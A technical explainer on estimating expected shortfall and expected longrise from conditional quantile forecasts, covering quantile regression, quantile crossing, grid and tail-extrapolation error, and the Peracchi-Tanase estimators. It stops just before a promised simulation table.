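# Estimating expected shortfall and expected longrise from conditional quantile forecasts

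## What expected shortfall and longrise are, and why quantiles determine them

Expected shortfall is the average outcome in the worst few percent of a probability distribution, and expected longrise is the average outcome in the best few percent. Banks and their regulators use expected shortfall to measure how much a portfolio could lose in bad markets, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the International Monetary Fund have applied both measures to forecasts of economic growth.

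Forecasters often have no complete distribution to average over, only a few quantiles, which are values that the outcome will fall below with a stated probability. For example, *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) reproduces five quantiles for GDP growth over four quarters from the December 2018 Tealbook, a briefing that Federal Reserve staff write before each meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates. The quantiles are in percentage points above or below the staff's own forecast.

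| Probability that growth falls below the value | 5% | 15% | 50% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth relative to the staff forecast | −1.7 | −1.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

So the staff saw a 5% chance that growth would undershoot their forecast by 1.7 points or more. Suppose a policymaker asks how large the miss would be, on average, across the worst 5% of outcomes. The average must be below −1.7, the mildest outcome in that group, but how far below depends on the more extreme outcomes, which the table's five numbers do not describe.

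### Quantiles and tail averages

Let $Y$ be the outcome and $F(y)$ the probability that $Y$ is at most $y$. For a quantile level $\tau$, a probability between 0 and 1, the $\tau$-quantile is

$$Q(\tau) = \inf\{y : F(y) \ge \tau\},$$

the smallest value that the outcome stays at or below with probability at least $\tau$. A conditional quantile is the same thing for a forecast distribution, given what the forecaster knows at the forecast date. It can move a great deal. In Liberty Street Economics' *What Is “Outlook-at-Risk?”* (2023), New York Fed economists put the 10% quantile of average US growth over the next four quarters at −9.9% in November 2008, when financial conditions were very tight, and at −0.1% in November 2019, when they were fairly easy.

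Now choose a tail level $\pi$, the share of probability to average over, often 5%. Expected shortfall (SF) and expected longrise (LR) are

$$SF(\pi) = \frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi} Q(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad LR(\pi) = \frac{1}{\pi}\int_{1-\pi}^{1} Q(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Expected shortfall is the average of the quantile function over probability levels from 0 to $\pi$, and expected longrise is its average over levels from $1-\pi$ to 1.

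It may not be obvious that an average of quantiles is also an average of bad outcomes. The link is a random number $U$ that is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. Feeding $U$ into the quantile function produces a variable $Q(U)$ with exactly the distribution of $Y$ (computers draw random numbers this way). Therefore

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi} Q(\tau)\,d\tau = E[\,Q(U) \mid U \le \pi\,].$$

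If $Y$ has a continuous distribution, $U \le \pi$ happens exactly when $Q(U) \le Q(\pi)$, apart from cases of probability zero. The right-hand side is then $E[Y \mid Y \le Q(\pi)]$, the average of $Y$ given that it is at or below its $\pi$-quantile.

Jumps in the distribution break that last step. Take a variable that Arellano (2009), in *Quantile methods*, uses to illustrate quantiles: it equals 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each with probability 0.2. At $\pi = 0.3$ the quantile is 2, and the average of $Y$ given $Y \le 2$ is 1.5. But the event $Y \le 2$ has probability 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 we wanted. The integral takes all of the 1s and only half of the 2s, and gives $(0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2)/0.3 \approx 1.33$. The general formula, which Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, derive with the same uniform-variable argument, subtracts the excess:

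$$\pi\, SF(\pi) = E\big[Y\,\mathbf{1}\{Y \le Q(\pi)\}\big] + Q(\pi)\big(\pi - P[Y \le Q(\pi)]\big).$$

The integral also changes continuously with the tail level $\pi$, whereas the conditional average can jump. In the five-value example, the conditional average jumps from 1 to 1.5 as $\pi$ passes 0.2. This difference hardly matters for GDP growth, which is practically continuous, but it matters for a portfolio of loans, where each loan either defaults or does not.

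### The word "longrise", and the sign

The term "expected longrise" comes from *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2016), a New York Fed staff report that the *American Economic Review* published in 2019. The paper defines shortfall and longrise by the two integrals above. Its introduction mistakenly describes shortfall as the "total probability mass" in the left tail. That probability is $\pi$ by construction, and shortfall is the average outcome in the tail, which varies over time. The paper's "95% expected longrise" is an average over the top 5%.

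Longrise needs no theory of its own. Flipping the sign of the outcome turns the distribution around, so that the $\tau$-quantile of $-Y$ is minus the $(1-\tau)$-quantile of $Y$ (where $F$ has flat stretches this can fail at isolated levels, which do not affect an integral). Substituting gives

$$SF_{-Y}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi} Q_Y(1-\tau)\,d\tau = -LR_Y(\pi).$$

The longrise of $Y$ is minus the shortfall of $-Y$, so any method for one tail also works for the other. For some variables, such as unemployment, the longrise describes the bad outcomes.

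From here on, shortfall keeps the units and sign of the outcome. A shortfall of −3 for GDP growth means that growth averages −3% in the bad tail, and a lower number means more downside risk. Much of the finance literature reverses the sign. Acerbi and Tasche call the quantity in the outcome's own sign the "tail mean" and flip its sign to get expected shortfall, so that a potential loss is a positive number. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2015) starts from losses $L = -Y$ and averages the quantiles of $L$ above a high level $\alpha$. Its expected shortfall at level $\alpha$ equals $-SF_Y(1-\alpha)$ here. *Risk measures beyond quantiles* (Daouia and Stupfler, 2025) reports that major regulators now prefer the 97.5% expected shortfall to a 99% quantile. That expected shortfall is the average over the worst 2.5% of returns, with the sign reversed.

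### What a tail average adds to a quantile

Value-at-risk, in finance, is a low quantile of the return distribution. The macroeconomic equivalent is growth-at-risk, a low conditional quantile of future GDP growth. Both show where the worst outcomes begin but not how bad those outcomes are. If every outcome below −1.7 in the Tealbook forecast became twice as bad, the 5% quantile would still be −1.7, but the expected shortfall would double.

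A second reason concerns adding risks together. Acerbi and Tasche give an example that can be read as two risky bonds. Suppose each bond loses 100 with probability 4%, and the two never default together. Each bond's 5% quantile is 0, because the probability of a loss is below 5%. A portfolio holding both loses 100 with probability 8%, so its 5% quantile is −100. The quantile therefore rates the portfolio as riskier than the two bonds separately. Shortfall does not have this defect. In the worst 5% of cases, a single bond loses 100 four times out of five, so its shortfall is −80. The portfolio's shortfall is −100, which is milder than the two bonds' sum of −160.

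That holds in general. Let $A$ be the event, of probability $\pi$, in which the sum $X+Y$ has its worst outcomes. The shortfall of the sum is the average of $X$ over $A$ plus the average of $Y$ over $A$. No event of probability $\pi$ gives $X$ a lower average than $X$'s own worst cases do, and the same goes for $Y$. Hence

$$SF_{X+Y}(\pi) \ge SF_X(\pi) + SF_Y(\pi).$$

When losses are written as positive numbers, the inequality reverses, and the risk of the whole is at most the sum of the risks of its parts. Statisticians call this property subadditivity. Acerbi and Tasche prove that it also holds for distributions with jumps.

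### Where conditional quantiles come from

The usual tool is quantile regression, which Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, introduced by extending ordinary sample quantiles to the linear model. An ordinary regression picks the line that minimises squared errors, and so tracks the mean. Quantile regression minimises the check loss instead, a tilted absolute error:

$$\rho_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau\,|u| & \text{if } u \ge 0,\\ (1-\tau)\,|u| & \text{if } u < 0, \end{cases}$$

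where $u$ is the outcome minus the fitted value. At $\tau = 0.05$ an outcome one point below the line costs 0.95 and an outcome one point above it costs only 0.05. The line therefore sinks until few outcomes lie beneath it.

It stops sinking at the right place. For a single fitted value $q$, a continuous distribution and no explanatory variables, raising $q$ slightly adds cost at rate $1-\tau$ for the outcomes below it, which have probability $F(q)$, and saves cost at rate $\tau$ for the rest. The slope of the expected loss is

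$$(1-\tau)F(q) - \tau\,(1-F(q)) = F(q) - \tau,$$

which is zero when $F(q) = \tau$, that is, at the $\tau$-quantile. The median is the case $\tau = 0.5$, where both sides weigh the same.

With explanatory variables $x_t$, such as current growth and an index of financial conditions, the forecaster chooses the coefficients $\beta_\tau$ that minimise the sum of $\rho_\tau(y_{t+h} - x_t'\beta_\tau)$ over the sample, where $h$ is the forecast horizon. The fitted conditional quantile is $x_t'\hat\beta_\tau$. The forecaster repeats this for every level in a finite set called the quantile grid. Because each level has its own coefficients, tight financial conditions can lower the 5% quantile sharply and leave the 95% quantile almost unchanged.

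With separate coefficients, the fitted lines for two quantiles can have different slopes. Such lines meet somewhere, and beyond that point the fitted 5% quantile lies above the fitted 10% quantile. This is called quantile crossing, and it cannot happen in a real distribution. Crossing can come from sampling noise or from a linear model that does not suit the data.

*Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2007) proposes a repair called rearrangement. It treats the fitted value at a uniformly random level $U$ as a random variable and replaces the faulty curve with that variable's quantiles. On a fine, evenly spaced grid, this amounts to sorting the fitted values. If the fits at 5, 10, 15 and 20% are −1.2, −1.6, −1.1 and −0.8, sorting swaps the first two and leaves the others unchanged.

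The sorted curve is never further from the true quantile curve than the original was, by any of the usual distance measures (the $L^p$ norms with $p \ge 1$), at any sample size and for any estimator. If the true quantiles at those four levels were −1.7, −1.3, −1.1 and −0.9, sorting would reduce the total absolute error from 0.9 to 0.3. Sorting moves the lowest values to the lowest levels, so it can lower the estimated shortfall but never raise it. Sorting is not always enough, though. Chernozhukov and his co-authors treat a curve that would still cross with unlimited data as a clear sign that the model is misspecified, and they recommend a more flexible model in that case.

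### The part of the tail with no fitted quantile

Sorting puts the fitted quantiles in order, but it cannot supply the ones that are missing. Call the lowest fitted level $\tau_1$. When it is smaller than the tail level, the shortfall splits in two:

$$SF(\pi) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^{\tau_1} Q(\tau)\,d\tau}_{\text{below the grid}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{\pi}\int_{\tau_1}^{\pi} Q(\tau)\,d\tau}_{\text{inside the grid}}.$$

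The two parts are very different problems. In the Tealbook forecast, with $\tau_1 = 5\%$, two thirds of the worst 15% tail lies between the 5% and 15% quantiles. Since a quantile function never falls, its average there is between −1.7 and −1.1. Linear interpolation between the two fitted quantiles gives −1.4, and any other possible shape would change the shortfall by at most 0.2 points.

The fitted quantiles give only an upper bound on the average over the lowest 5%. It can be no higher than −1.7, but it could be −2 or −10. Estimating it requires assuming a shape for the quantile function beyond the last fitted level, which is called tail extrapolation. A normal distribution through the 5% and 15% quantiles gives an average of about −2.1. A t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, gives about −2.5 when fitted to the same two points. The average is infinite if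 the tail index, the exponent that describes how quickly extreme outcomes become rarer, is 1 or below.

Over the worst 15%, the normal and t answers are much closer, at about −1.6 and −1.7, because the region below the 5% quantile, where they disagree, carries only a third of the weight. When the tail level is 5% and the grid also starts at 5%, that region carries all the weight. The inside integral is then zero, no fitted quantile lies inside the tail, and the shortfall depends entirely on extrapolation from quantiles at its edge and above. This is common. *Vulnerable Growth* averages over the worst 5% with a grid of 5, 25, 75 and 95%. The monthly growth distributions described in the New York Fed's *Technical Background* (2023) are based on quantiles at 10, 25, 75 and 90%, so even a worst-10% average would have no fitted quantile inside its tail. The longrise has the same problem above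 the highest fitted level.

Fitting quantiles at lower levels is the natural remedy, but the data limit how low the levels can go. The *Vulnerable Growth* sample, which covers the US quarterly from 1973 to 2015, has about 170 observations. Eight or nine of them fall below a 5% line and one or two below a 1% line, which is too few to estimate reliably how the 1% quantile varies with financial conditions. Ten years of daily stock returns give roughly 2,500 observations, about 25 of them below the 1% line. A grid of levels that starts at 1% still leaves the lowest fifth of the 5% tail to extrapolation.

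## How the quantile grid changes the answer when the true distribution is known

A shortfall computed from fitted quantiles contains error from sampling noise in the quantiles and from the gaps in the grid. Using the exact quantiles of a known distribution removes the noise, so any remaining error comes from the grid and the rule for averaging over it. Figures in this section without a cited source are original calculations made this way.

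The tail level is 5% unless stated otherwise, and there are two test distributions. The standard normal has thin tails. Its shortfall is

$$SF(\pi) = -\frac{\varphi(Q(\pi))}{\pi},$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. At 5% the quantile is −1.645 and the shortfall is −2.063.

The t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has heavy tails. Its tail index is 3, which means that far out in the tail, outcomes twice as extreme are about eight times rarer. Its density is $f(y) = 3.308/(3+y^2)^2$, and its shortfall works out as

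$$SF(\pi) = -\frac{1.654}{\pi\,(3 + Q(\pi)^2)}.$$

With a 5% quantile of −2.353, that gives −3.874.

Daily stock returns mostly fall between these two cases after a model accounts for changing volatility. *Backtesting Expected Shortfall via Multi-Quantile Regression* (Couperier and Leymarie, 2020) estimates 5 degrees of freedom for the S&P 500 from 2013 to 2017 and 9 from 1997 to 2007. *Nonparametric Expected Shortfall Forecasting Incorporating Weighted Quantiles* (Storti and Wang, 2020) simulates returns with 10 degrees of freedom to match its average estimate for real stock indices.

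### Three averaging rules

Divide the tail into $N$ strips of equal width $h = \pi/N$. The right-endpoint average takes the quantile at the upper end of each strip:

$$R_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q(ih).$$

With four strips, the levels are 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5%. The normal quantiles at these levels are −2.241, −1.960, −1.780 and −1.645, and their average is −1.907. Emmer and colleagues propose using this four-level average to backtest shortfall.

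The midpoint average takes the quantile in the middle of each strip:

$$M_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q\big((i-\tfrac12)h\big).$$

With four strips, the levels are 0.625, 1.875, 3.125 and 4.375%, and the normal quantiles are −2.498, −2.080, −1.863 and −1.709. Their average is −2.037, which is much closer to the true expected shortfall of −2.063 for the same number of quantiles.

The third rule, the trapezoid rule, joins neighbouring quantiles with straight lines and adds up the areas under them. The area between levels $a$ and $b$ is $(b-a)\,(Q(a)+Q(b))/2$, because a straight line's average height is the mean of its two ends. Interpolating linearly between fitted quantiles and then integrating is therefore the same as using the trapezoid rule.

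The trapezoid rule has a difficulty at the bottom. It needs a value at level 0, and for both test distributions that value is minus infinity. The lines have to stop at the lowest level $h$, and something else has to fill the last strip. The simplest choice is to hold the quantile function flat at $Q(h)$. On the same levels as the right-endpoint average, this gives

$$T_N = R_N + \frac{Q(h) - Q(\pi)}{2N}.$$

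The tables show all three rules with exact quantiles, with the percentage error in brackets. Every entry is too mild.

**Standard normal, 5% tail, true shortfall −2.063 (own calculations)**

| Points | Right-endpoint | Midpoint | Trapezoid, flat below the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.907 (7.6%) | −2.037 (1.2%) | −1.981 (3.9%) |
| 10 | −1.987 (3.7%) | −2.053 (0.5%) | −2.034 (1.4%) |
| 50 | −2.043 (0.9%) | −2.061 (0.1%) | −2.058 (0.2%) |
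| 100 | −2.052 (0.5%) | −2.062 (under 0.1%) | −2.060 (0.1%) |

**t with three degrees of freedom, 5% tail, true shortfall −3.874 (own calculations)**

| Points | Right-endpoint | Midpoint | Trapezoid, flat below the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3.098 (20.0%) | −3.592 (7.3%) | −3.326 (14.1%) |
| 10 | −3.408 (12.0%) | −3.721 (4.0%) | −3.583 (7.5%) |
| 50 | −3.697 (4.6%) | −3.822 (1.4%) | −3.776 (2.5%) |
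| 100 | −3.760 (3.0%) | −3.841 (0.9%) | −3.812 (1.6%) |

Rescaling either distribution would change the shortfalls but not the percentage errors. The t-distribution here has a variance of 3, and dividing the variable by $\sqrt{3}$ to give it unit variance leaves the errors at 20%, 12% and so on.

### Why the errors point the way they do

The right-endpoint average is too mild for any distribution, because the upper end of a strip is always the mildest value in it.

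The other two rules depend on how the quantile function bends. Differentiating $F(Q(\tau)) = \tau$ once and then again gives

$$Q'(\tau) = \frac{1}{f(Q(\tau))}, \qquad Q''(\tau) = -\frac{f'(Q(\tau))}{f(Q(\tau))^3}.$$

In the lower tail the density $f$ rises towards the centre of the distribution, so $f'$ is positive, $Q''$ is negative and the quantile function $Q$ is concave. $Q$ rises steeply from minus infinity and then more slowly.

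The midpoint average gives too mild an estimate of expected shortfall when the quantile curve is concave. A concave curve lies below its tangent at the middle of each strip, and the tangent's average over the strip equals the midpoint value, so the curve's true average is lower. This also holds for the bottom strip, where the curve drops without limit.

A straight line between two points on a concave curve lies below the curve, so the trapezoid rule is slightly too severe inside the grid. The flat piece below the grid is too mild. With four points and the normal distribution, the lines make the shortfall 0.005 too severe and the flat piece makes it 0.087 too mild, so the estimate is 0.081 too mild overall. The flat piece also causes the larger error in every other trapezoid entry in the tables.

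Curvature also settles a question that Harper leaves open in *What's the effect of increasing the number of tail slices above VaR on ES?*, a post on a forum for students of financial risk. The post discusses a method from a textbook by Kevin Dowd, which cuts the tail into $n$ slices and averages the $n-1$ quantiles between them. For the normal distribution, Dowd reports that the estimate grows more severe with $n$ and converges to 2.063 (with losses as positive numbers). With exact normal quantiles, ten slices give 2.025 and twenty give 2.040. Harper expects almost any distribution to behave this way but does not claim it.

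A short argument shows when this must happen. Write $L(\tau) = -Q(\tau)$ for the loss at each level, and measure levels as fractions of the tail, so that the quantiles sit at $1/n, 2/n, \dots, (n-1)/n$. Each of these lies between two neighbours on the grid with one more slice:

$$\frac{r}{n} = \frac{n-r}{n}\cdot\frac{r}{n+1} + \frac{r}{n}\cdot\frac{r+1}{n+1}.$$

If $L$ is convex (equivalently, $Q$ is concave), then $L(r/n)$ is at most the same weighted average of the two neighbouring losses. Summing over $r$ gives each of the $n$ new quantiles a total weight of $(n-1)/n$, so the old average cannot exceed the new one. Adding slices therefore never makes the estimate less severe, as long as the density falls steadily away from the centre throughout the tail. This can fail if the distribution has a second bump in its tail, as the returns of a portfolio with one large loan that may default can.

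### How fast the errors shrink

The right-endpoint error has two sources, which are roughly

$$SF(\pi) - R_N \approx -\frac{1}{N}\Big[\underbrace{Q(h) - SF(h)}_{\text{bottom strip}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\big(Q(\pi) - Q(h)\big)}_{\text{all other strips}}\Big].$$

In the bottom strip, the right-endpoint average uses the mildest value $Q(h)$ in place of the true average $SF(h)$. In each of the other strips, it overshoots by about half the rise across the strip, which adds up to half the total rise from $Q(h)$ to $Q(\pi)$. The trapezoid rule removes almost all of this second error but doesn't change the error in the bottom strip. With 100 points and the t-distribution, the two terms in the bracket are 6.5 and 5.3. The predicted errors are therefore 0.118 for the right-endpoint average and 0.065 for the trapezoid rule, and the actual errors are 0.115 and 0.062.

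The bottom strip decides the speed. Suppose the tail index is $\nu$, so that the quantile function behaves like $-c\,\tau^{-1/\nu}$ close to level 0. The average over the bottom strip is then $\nu/(\nu-1)$ times the quantile at its upper end, which is 1.5 times for $\nu = 3$. The gap between the two grows like $N^{1/\nu}$ as the strip narrows, while its weight shrinks like $1/N$. The error therefore falls like

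$$N^{-(1 - 1/\nu)}.$$

For the t-distribution, the error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-2/3}$, where $N$ is the number of points, so doubling $N$ removes only about 37% of it. The midpoint column of the table closely matches this rate, since going from 4 to 100 points cuts the error by a factor of 8.6 and $25^{2/3}$ is 8.5. At 100 points, about 95% of the error comes from the bottom strip, which covers 0.05% of the distribution. For the normal, the gap in the bottom strip narrows slowly as the strip gets thinner, so the midpoint error falls a little faster than $1/N$.

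Textbooks give a faster rate for smooth functions on a finite interval, where the midpoint and trapezoid errors fall like $1/N^2$. That result assumes a bounded second derivative, and Pandey, Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *Estimation of Spectral Risk Measures*, explain why the assumption fails here. If a variable has no limit to how bad it can get, its density comes arbitrarily close to zero, so $1/f$ has no upper bound. They also show that $f'/f^3$ can stay bounded only if the variable is bounded. To prove error bounds for normal and exponential data, they first cut off sample values beyond a threshold that rises with the sample size.

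Experiments on a related problem are consistent with this. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of quantiles that gives more weight to worse outcomes, and expected shortfall is the special case with equal weights over the tail. *Extreme Spectral Risk Measures* (2011) compares the trapezoid rule, Simpson's rule (which joins the points with parabolas) and two methods that use evenly scattered points. All of them underestimate the risk when the number of slices is small, and the paper settles on the trapezoid rule with one million slices. *Exponential Spectral Risk Measures* (2011) finds Simpson's rule only marginally better than the trapezoid rule, although it would be far better on a smooth, bounded function, where its error falls like $1/N^4$. Both papers calculate the quantiles from a formula, so a million slices take almost no computing time, but that many slices are impractical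 for a forecaster who must fit each quantile to data.

For an error of 1% under the normal distribution, five points are enough for the midpoint average, while the right-endpoint average needs almost 50. Under the t-distribution, the midpoint average needs about 80 points and the right-endpoint average about 550. The lowest of the 80 midpoints is at level 0.03%, an event that happens once in 3,200 days. The lowest of the 550 right endpoints is at 0.009%, or once in 11,000 days. A ten-year sample of daily returns is shorter than either period, so it does not contain the information these averages require.

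### Published claims about how many quantiles are enough

Couperier and Leymarie approximate expected shortfall at the 2.5% tail level with the right-endpoint average of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 quantiles. They plot the approximation against the exact shortfall for a model of S&P 500 returns whose shocks follow a t-distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. They report that the two coincide almost completely with six or more quantiles.

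The 2.5% shortfall of that t-distribution is −2.884. With its exact quantiles, six right endpoints give −2.688, which is 6.8% too mild, and twelve give −2.766, which is 4.1% too mild. Errors of this size are still hard to see on a chart of ten years of returns, because in the paper's model the approximate and exact shortfall rise and fall together with volatility. The difference does not matter for ranking calm and turbulent days, but a bank that sets aside capital in proportion to its shortfall would hold almost 7% too little if it used six endpoints.

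Simulations with the midpoint rule are closer to the exact figures. *Expected Shortfall estimators and their use in asset allocation* (Tanase, 2010) averages regression quantiles at the midpoint levels with equal weights. In a simulated model with normal shocks of unit variance, five quantiles fitted to 250 observations give a 5% shortfall that is too mild by 0.024 or 0.030 on average, depending on the value of the predictor. Five exact quantiles at the midpoints give a shortfall that is too mild by 0.020, so the grid explains most of that bias. With 20 quantiles and 1,000 observations, the simulated bias is 0.010 or 0.012, of which the grid accounts for 0.005. The estimates vary by 0.08 or more from sample to sample, so the midpoint rule's own error matters little for thin tails.

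A rule for when to stop adding quantiles can also stop too early, because a slowly converging sum changes little at each step even when it is far from its limit. For example, *Quantile-based modeling of scale dynamics in financial returns* (Liu and Luger, 2026) adds right endpoints until the estimate changes by less than 0.0001. With exact normal quantiles, going from 99 to 100 points changes the estimate by about 0.0001, but the estimate is still 0.011 from its limit, about a hundred times as much.

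### The weight of the lowest 1%

The calculations so far used quantiles at any level, however low, but with real data the grid has a lowest fitted level. For example, the lowest level is 1% in a grid of whole percentiles, with quantiles at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5%.

The lowest 1% of the normal distribution lies below this grid and averages −2.665 by the formulas above. It makes up a fifth of the 5% tail, so it contributes $0.2 \times 2.665 = 0.533$ of the total shortfall of 2.063, or 26%. For the t-distribution, the lowest 1% averages −7.003 and contributes 1.401 of 3.874, or 36%. These shares do not depend on any averaging rule.

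Suppose a forecaster joins the five percentiles with straight lines and holds the quantile function flat below 1%. The table splits the result into two parts.

**5% shortfall from exact quantiles at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% (own calculations, rounded)**

| Part of the tail | Normal: true | Normal: from the grid | t: true | t: from the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1% and 5%, straight lines | −1.530 | −1.534 | −2.474 | −2.497 |
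| Below 1%, held flat | −0.533 | −0.465 | −1.401 | −0.908 |
| Whole tail | −2.063 | −1.999 | −3.874 | −3.405 |

Interpolating with straight lines between the percentiles causes errors of only 0.005 for the normal and 0.023 for the t. Almost all of the shortfall's error comes from below the 1% quantile, where it is 0.068 for the normal and 0.492 for the t. Fitting extra quantiles at 1.5% or 2.5% could remove only the small errors. Reducing the large ones requires a better assumption about the region below 1%, such as a normal or Pareto curve instead of the flat line.

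Storti and Wang test the effect of adding quantile levels above a fixed floor. They simulate 1,000 series of 1,900 daily returns, each with changing volatility and t-distributed shocks. They fit quantiles at equally spaced levels between the floor and 2.5%, and average them with equal weights. The true 2.5% shortfall averages −1.743, and the table gives the estimates' errors as a percentage of that figure.

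| Number of levels | Floor at 0.5% | Floor at 1% | Floor at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1% | 12.0% | 15.7% |
| 5 | 7.2% | 12.3% | 15.8% |
| 10 | 7.9% | 12.6% | 15.9% |
| 50 | 8.3% | 12.7% | 15.9% |

Adding quantiles makes the plain average less accurate. With three levels, the lowest (0.5%) quantile gets a third of the weight, which partly makes up for leaving out the outcomes below it. With 50 levels, it gets only a fiftieth, and the average is close to the mean of the quantile function between 0.5% and 2.5%, which excludes the worst 0.5% of outcomes.

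The grid causes these errors, and noise in the fitted quantiles contributes almost nothing, because exact quantiles give nearly the same errors. For the t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, the expected shortfall estimate from three exact quantiles, starting at a floor of 0.5%, is 6.3% too mild, compared with 6.1% in the simulations. With an unlimited number of levels above the same floor, the error is 8.6%, compared with 8.3%.

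One remedy is to weight the lowest quantile for the whole stretch from 0 up to its level, which is the flat fill used above. This stops the deterioration, since more levels can then only improve the part inside the grid, but it still leaves the tail too mild. Storti and Wang instead add a constant to the average and estimate it from past returns by minimising a joint loss function for a quantile and a shortfall. This reduces the error to less than 1% with a floor of 0.5%, and to 1.2% with a floor of 1.5%.

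That is a large gain, but the test is favourable. The simulated shocks follow the same distribution throughout, so a constant learned from the past remains right for the next day. If the tail changed shape over time, a fixed constant would correct for the average past tail and miss the change. The constant must also be learned from few observations, since only about 48 of 1,900 returns fall in the worst 2.5%.

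### The same errors in the upper tail

Both test distributions are symmetric around zero, so their 5% longrises are 2.063 for the normal and 3.874 for the t. The shortfall errors carry over with the opposite sign, so the estimated longrise is always too low. Four quantiles give 1.907 for the normal and 3.098 for the t, which are 7.6% and 20% below the true values.

The quantile levels must also be mirrored for the upper tail. The counterpart of the right-endpoint average uses the *lower* end of each strip, at 95, 96.25, 97.5 and 98.75%. Using the right endpoints again would put the last quantile at 100%, where it is infinite. The midpoint average uses the middle of each strip in both tails, so its rule doesn't change. The highest 1% of outcomes contributes 26% of the normal longrise and 36% of the t longrise, so an estimate from a grid that ends at the 99% quantile relies on extrapolation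 for that share.

Coarse grids pull both tails towards the centre, so they also make a forecast look less uncertain. With four right endpoints, the estimated distance between the normal distribution's longrise and shortfall is 3.81, and the true distance is 4.13.

For a lopsided distribution, the errors in shortfall and longrise differ. One example has a lower tail like the t-distribution's and an upper tail like the normal's. Its true 5% shortfall and longrise are −3.874 and 2.063, so the shortfall is 1.88 times as large as the longrise. Estimates from four quantiles in each tail are −3.098 and 1.907, a ratio of 1.62. The coarse grid therefore understates the asymmetry between downside and upside risk, even though its quantiles are exact.

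## Integrating many regression quantiles: Peracchi and Tanase

Fitting the quantiles to data adds sampling noise to the grid error, and the noise is worst at the low levels that a fine grid needs. Peracchi and Tanase (2008), in *On estimating the conditional expected shortfall*, start from two equivalent ways of writing the shortfall when the predictors take the value $x$:

$$SF(\pi \mid x) = \frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi} Q(\tau \mid x)\,d\tau = Q(\pi \mid x) - \frac{1}{\pi}\int_{-\infty}^{Q(\pi \mid x)} F(y \mid x)\,dy.$$

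The first expression is the definition, and the second follows from integration by parts. The second is the edge of the tail, $Q(\pi \mid x)$, minus the average distance by which tail outcomes fall below it. Replacing $Q$ or $F$ with an estimate gives two estimators. They coincide when there are no predictors, and both equal the average of the worst $\pi T$ of $T$ observations if $\pi T$ is a whole number. With predictors they can differ, because a fitted quantile function and a separately fitted distribution function need not match.

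### Averaging the coefficients

The first estimator uses linear quantile regressions at levels $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$ inside the tail. Each gives a coefficient vector $\hat\beta(\tau_i)$, and the shortfall is a weighted average of the fitted quantiles. Since every fitted quantile is linear in $x$, the average is too:

$$\widehat{SF}(\pi \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, x'\hat\beta(\tau_i) = x'\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\hat\beta(\tau_i)\Big).$$

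Peracchi and Tanase use equal weights $1/N$ and the midpoint levels from the previous section. As an example with invented coefficients, suppose a forecaster of GDP growth has two predictors, current growth and an index of financial conditions, and fits quantile regressions at five levels in the 5% tail.

| Level | Intercept | Current growth | Financial conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −3.4 | 0.10 | −1.9 |
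| 1.5% | −2.6 | 0.20 | −1.6 |
| 2.5% | −2.2 | 0.25 | −1.4 |
| 3.5% | −2.0 | 0.30 | −1.3 |
| 4.5% | −1.8 | 0.40 | −1.3 |
| **Average** | **−2.4** | **0.25** | **−1.5** |

If current growth is 2 and the index is 1, the fitted quantiles are −5.1, −3.8, −3.1, −2.7 and −2.3, which average −3.4. The averaged coefficients give the same answer: $-2.4 + 0.25 \times 2 - 1.5 \times 1 = -3.4$. The coefficient on the index means that tightening financial conditions by one unit lowers the shortfall by 1.5 points.

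These lines cross when the economy is weak. If current growth is −5 and the index is 0, the fitted quantiles are −3.9, −3.6, −3.45, −3.5 and −3.8. Sorting them would leave the estimated shortfall at −3.65, because it is an equally weighted average. But the crossing distorts comparisons between the shortfall and individual quantiles. Here the shortfall is milder than the fitted 4.5% quantile of −3.8, which should be the mildest value in the average. Sorting would change the estimate if the weights were unequal, or if the fitted quantile for a level above 5% fell below one of those in the tail.

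Peracchi and Tanase point out that fitted quantiles cannot cross at the sample average of the predictors. The quantiles may cross at unusual predictor values, especially when the spread of outcomes changes with the predictors.

### Fitting probabilities instead of quantiles

The second estimator uses several thresholds in the lower tail. For each threshold, a logistic regression estimates the probability that the outcome is at or below it, given the predictors. The area under the straight lines joining these probabilities gives the second integral.

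Suppose the fitted 5% quantile is −2 and the fitted probabilities are 2% at −3, 0.5% at −4 and zero at −5. The areas of the three strips are 0.035, 0.0125 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.05. Dividing by the tail level of 0.05 gives 1, so the shortfall is $-2 - 1 = -3$.

The paper sets the probability to zero at the smallest outcome in the sample, which rules out any worse outcome. Separate logistic regressions can also contradict one another by giving a lower probability at a higher threshold. A second version prevents this by estimating the probability that the outcome falls between two neighbouring thresholds, given that it is above the lower one. It then multiplies the probabilities of staying above each threshold in turn.

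### The simulations

The paper compares these methods on simulated data with a known shortfall. There is a single standard normal predictor $X$. Given $X$, the outcome is normal with mean $-1 + X$ and a standard deviation of 1 in one design and $1 + 0.25X$ in the other. The paper simulates 1,000 samples at each of three sample sizes, 250, 500 and 1,000. A fourth method, the local average, takes a weighted mean of the outcomes below a fitted quantile, with more weight on observations whose predictor is close to $x$.

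The table shows the root mean squared error, which combines bias and noise, of the estimated 5% shortfall at the predictor's median ($x = 0$) and 10th percentile ($x = -1.28$).

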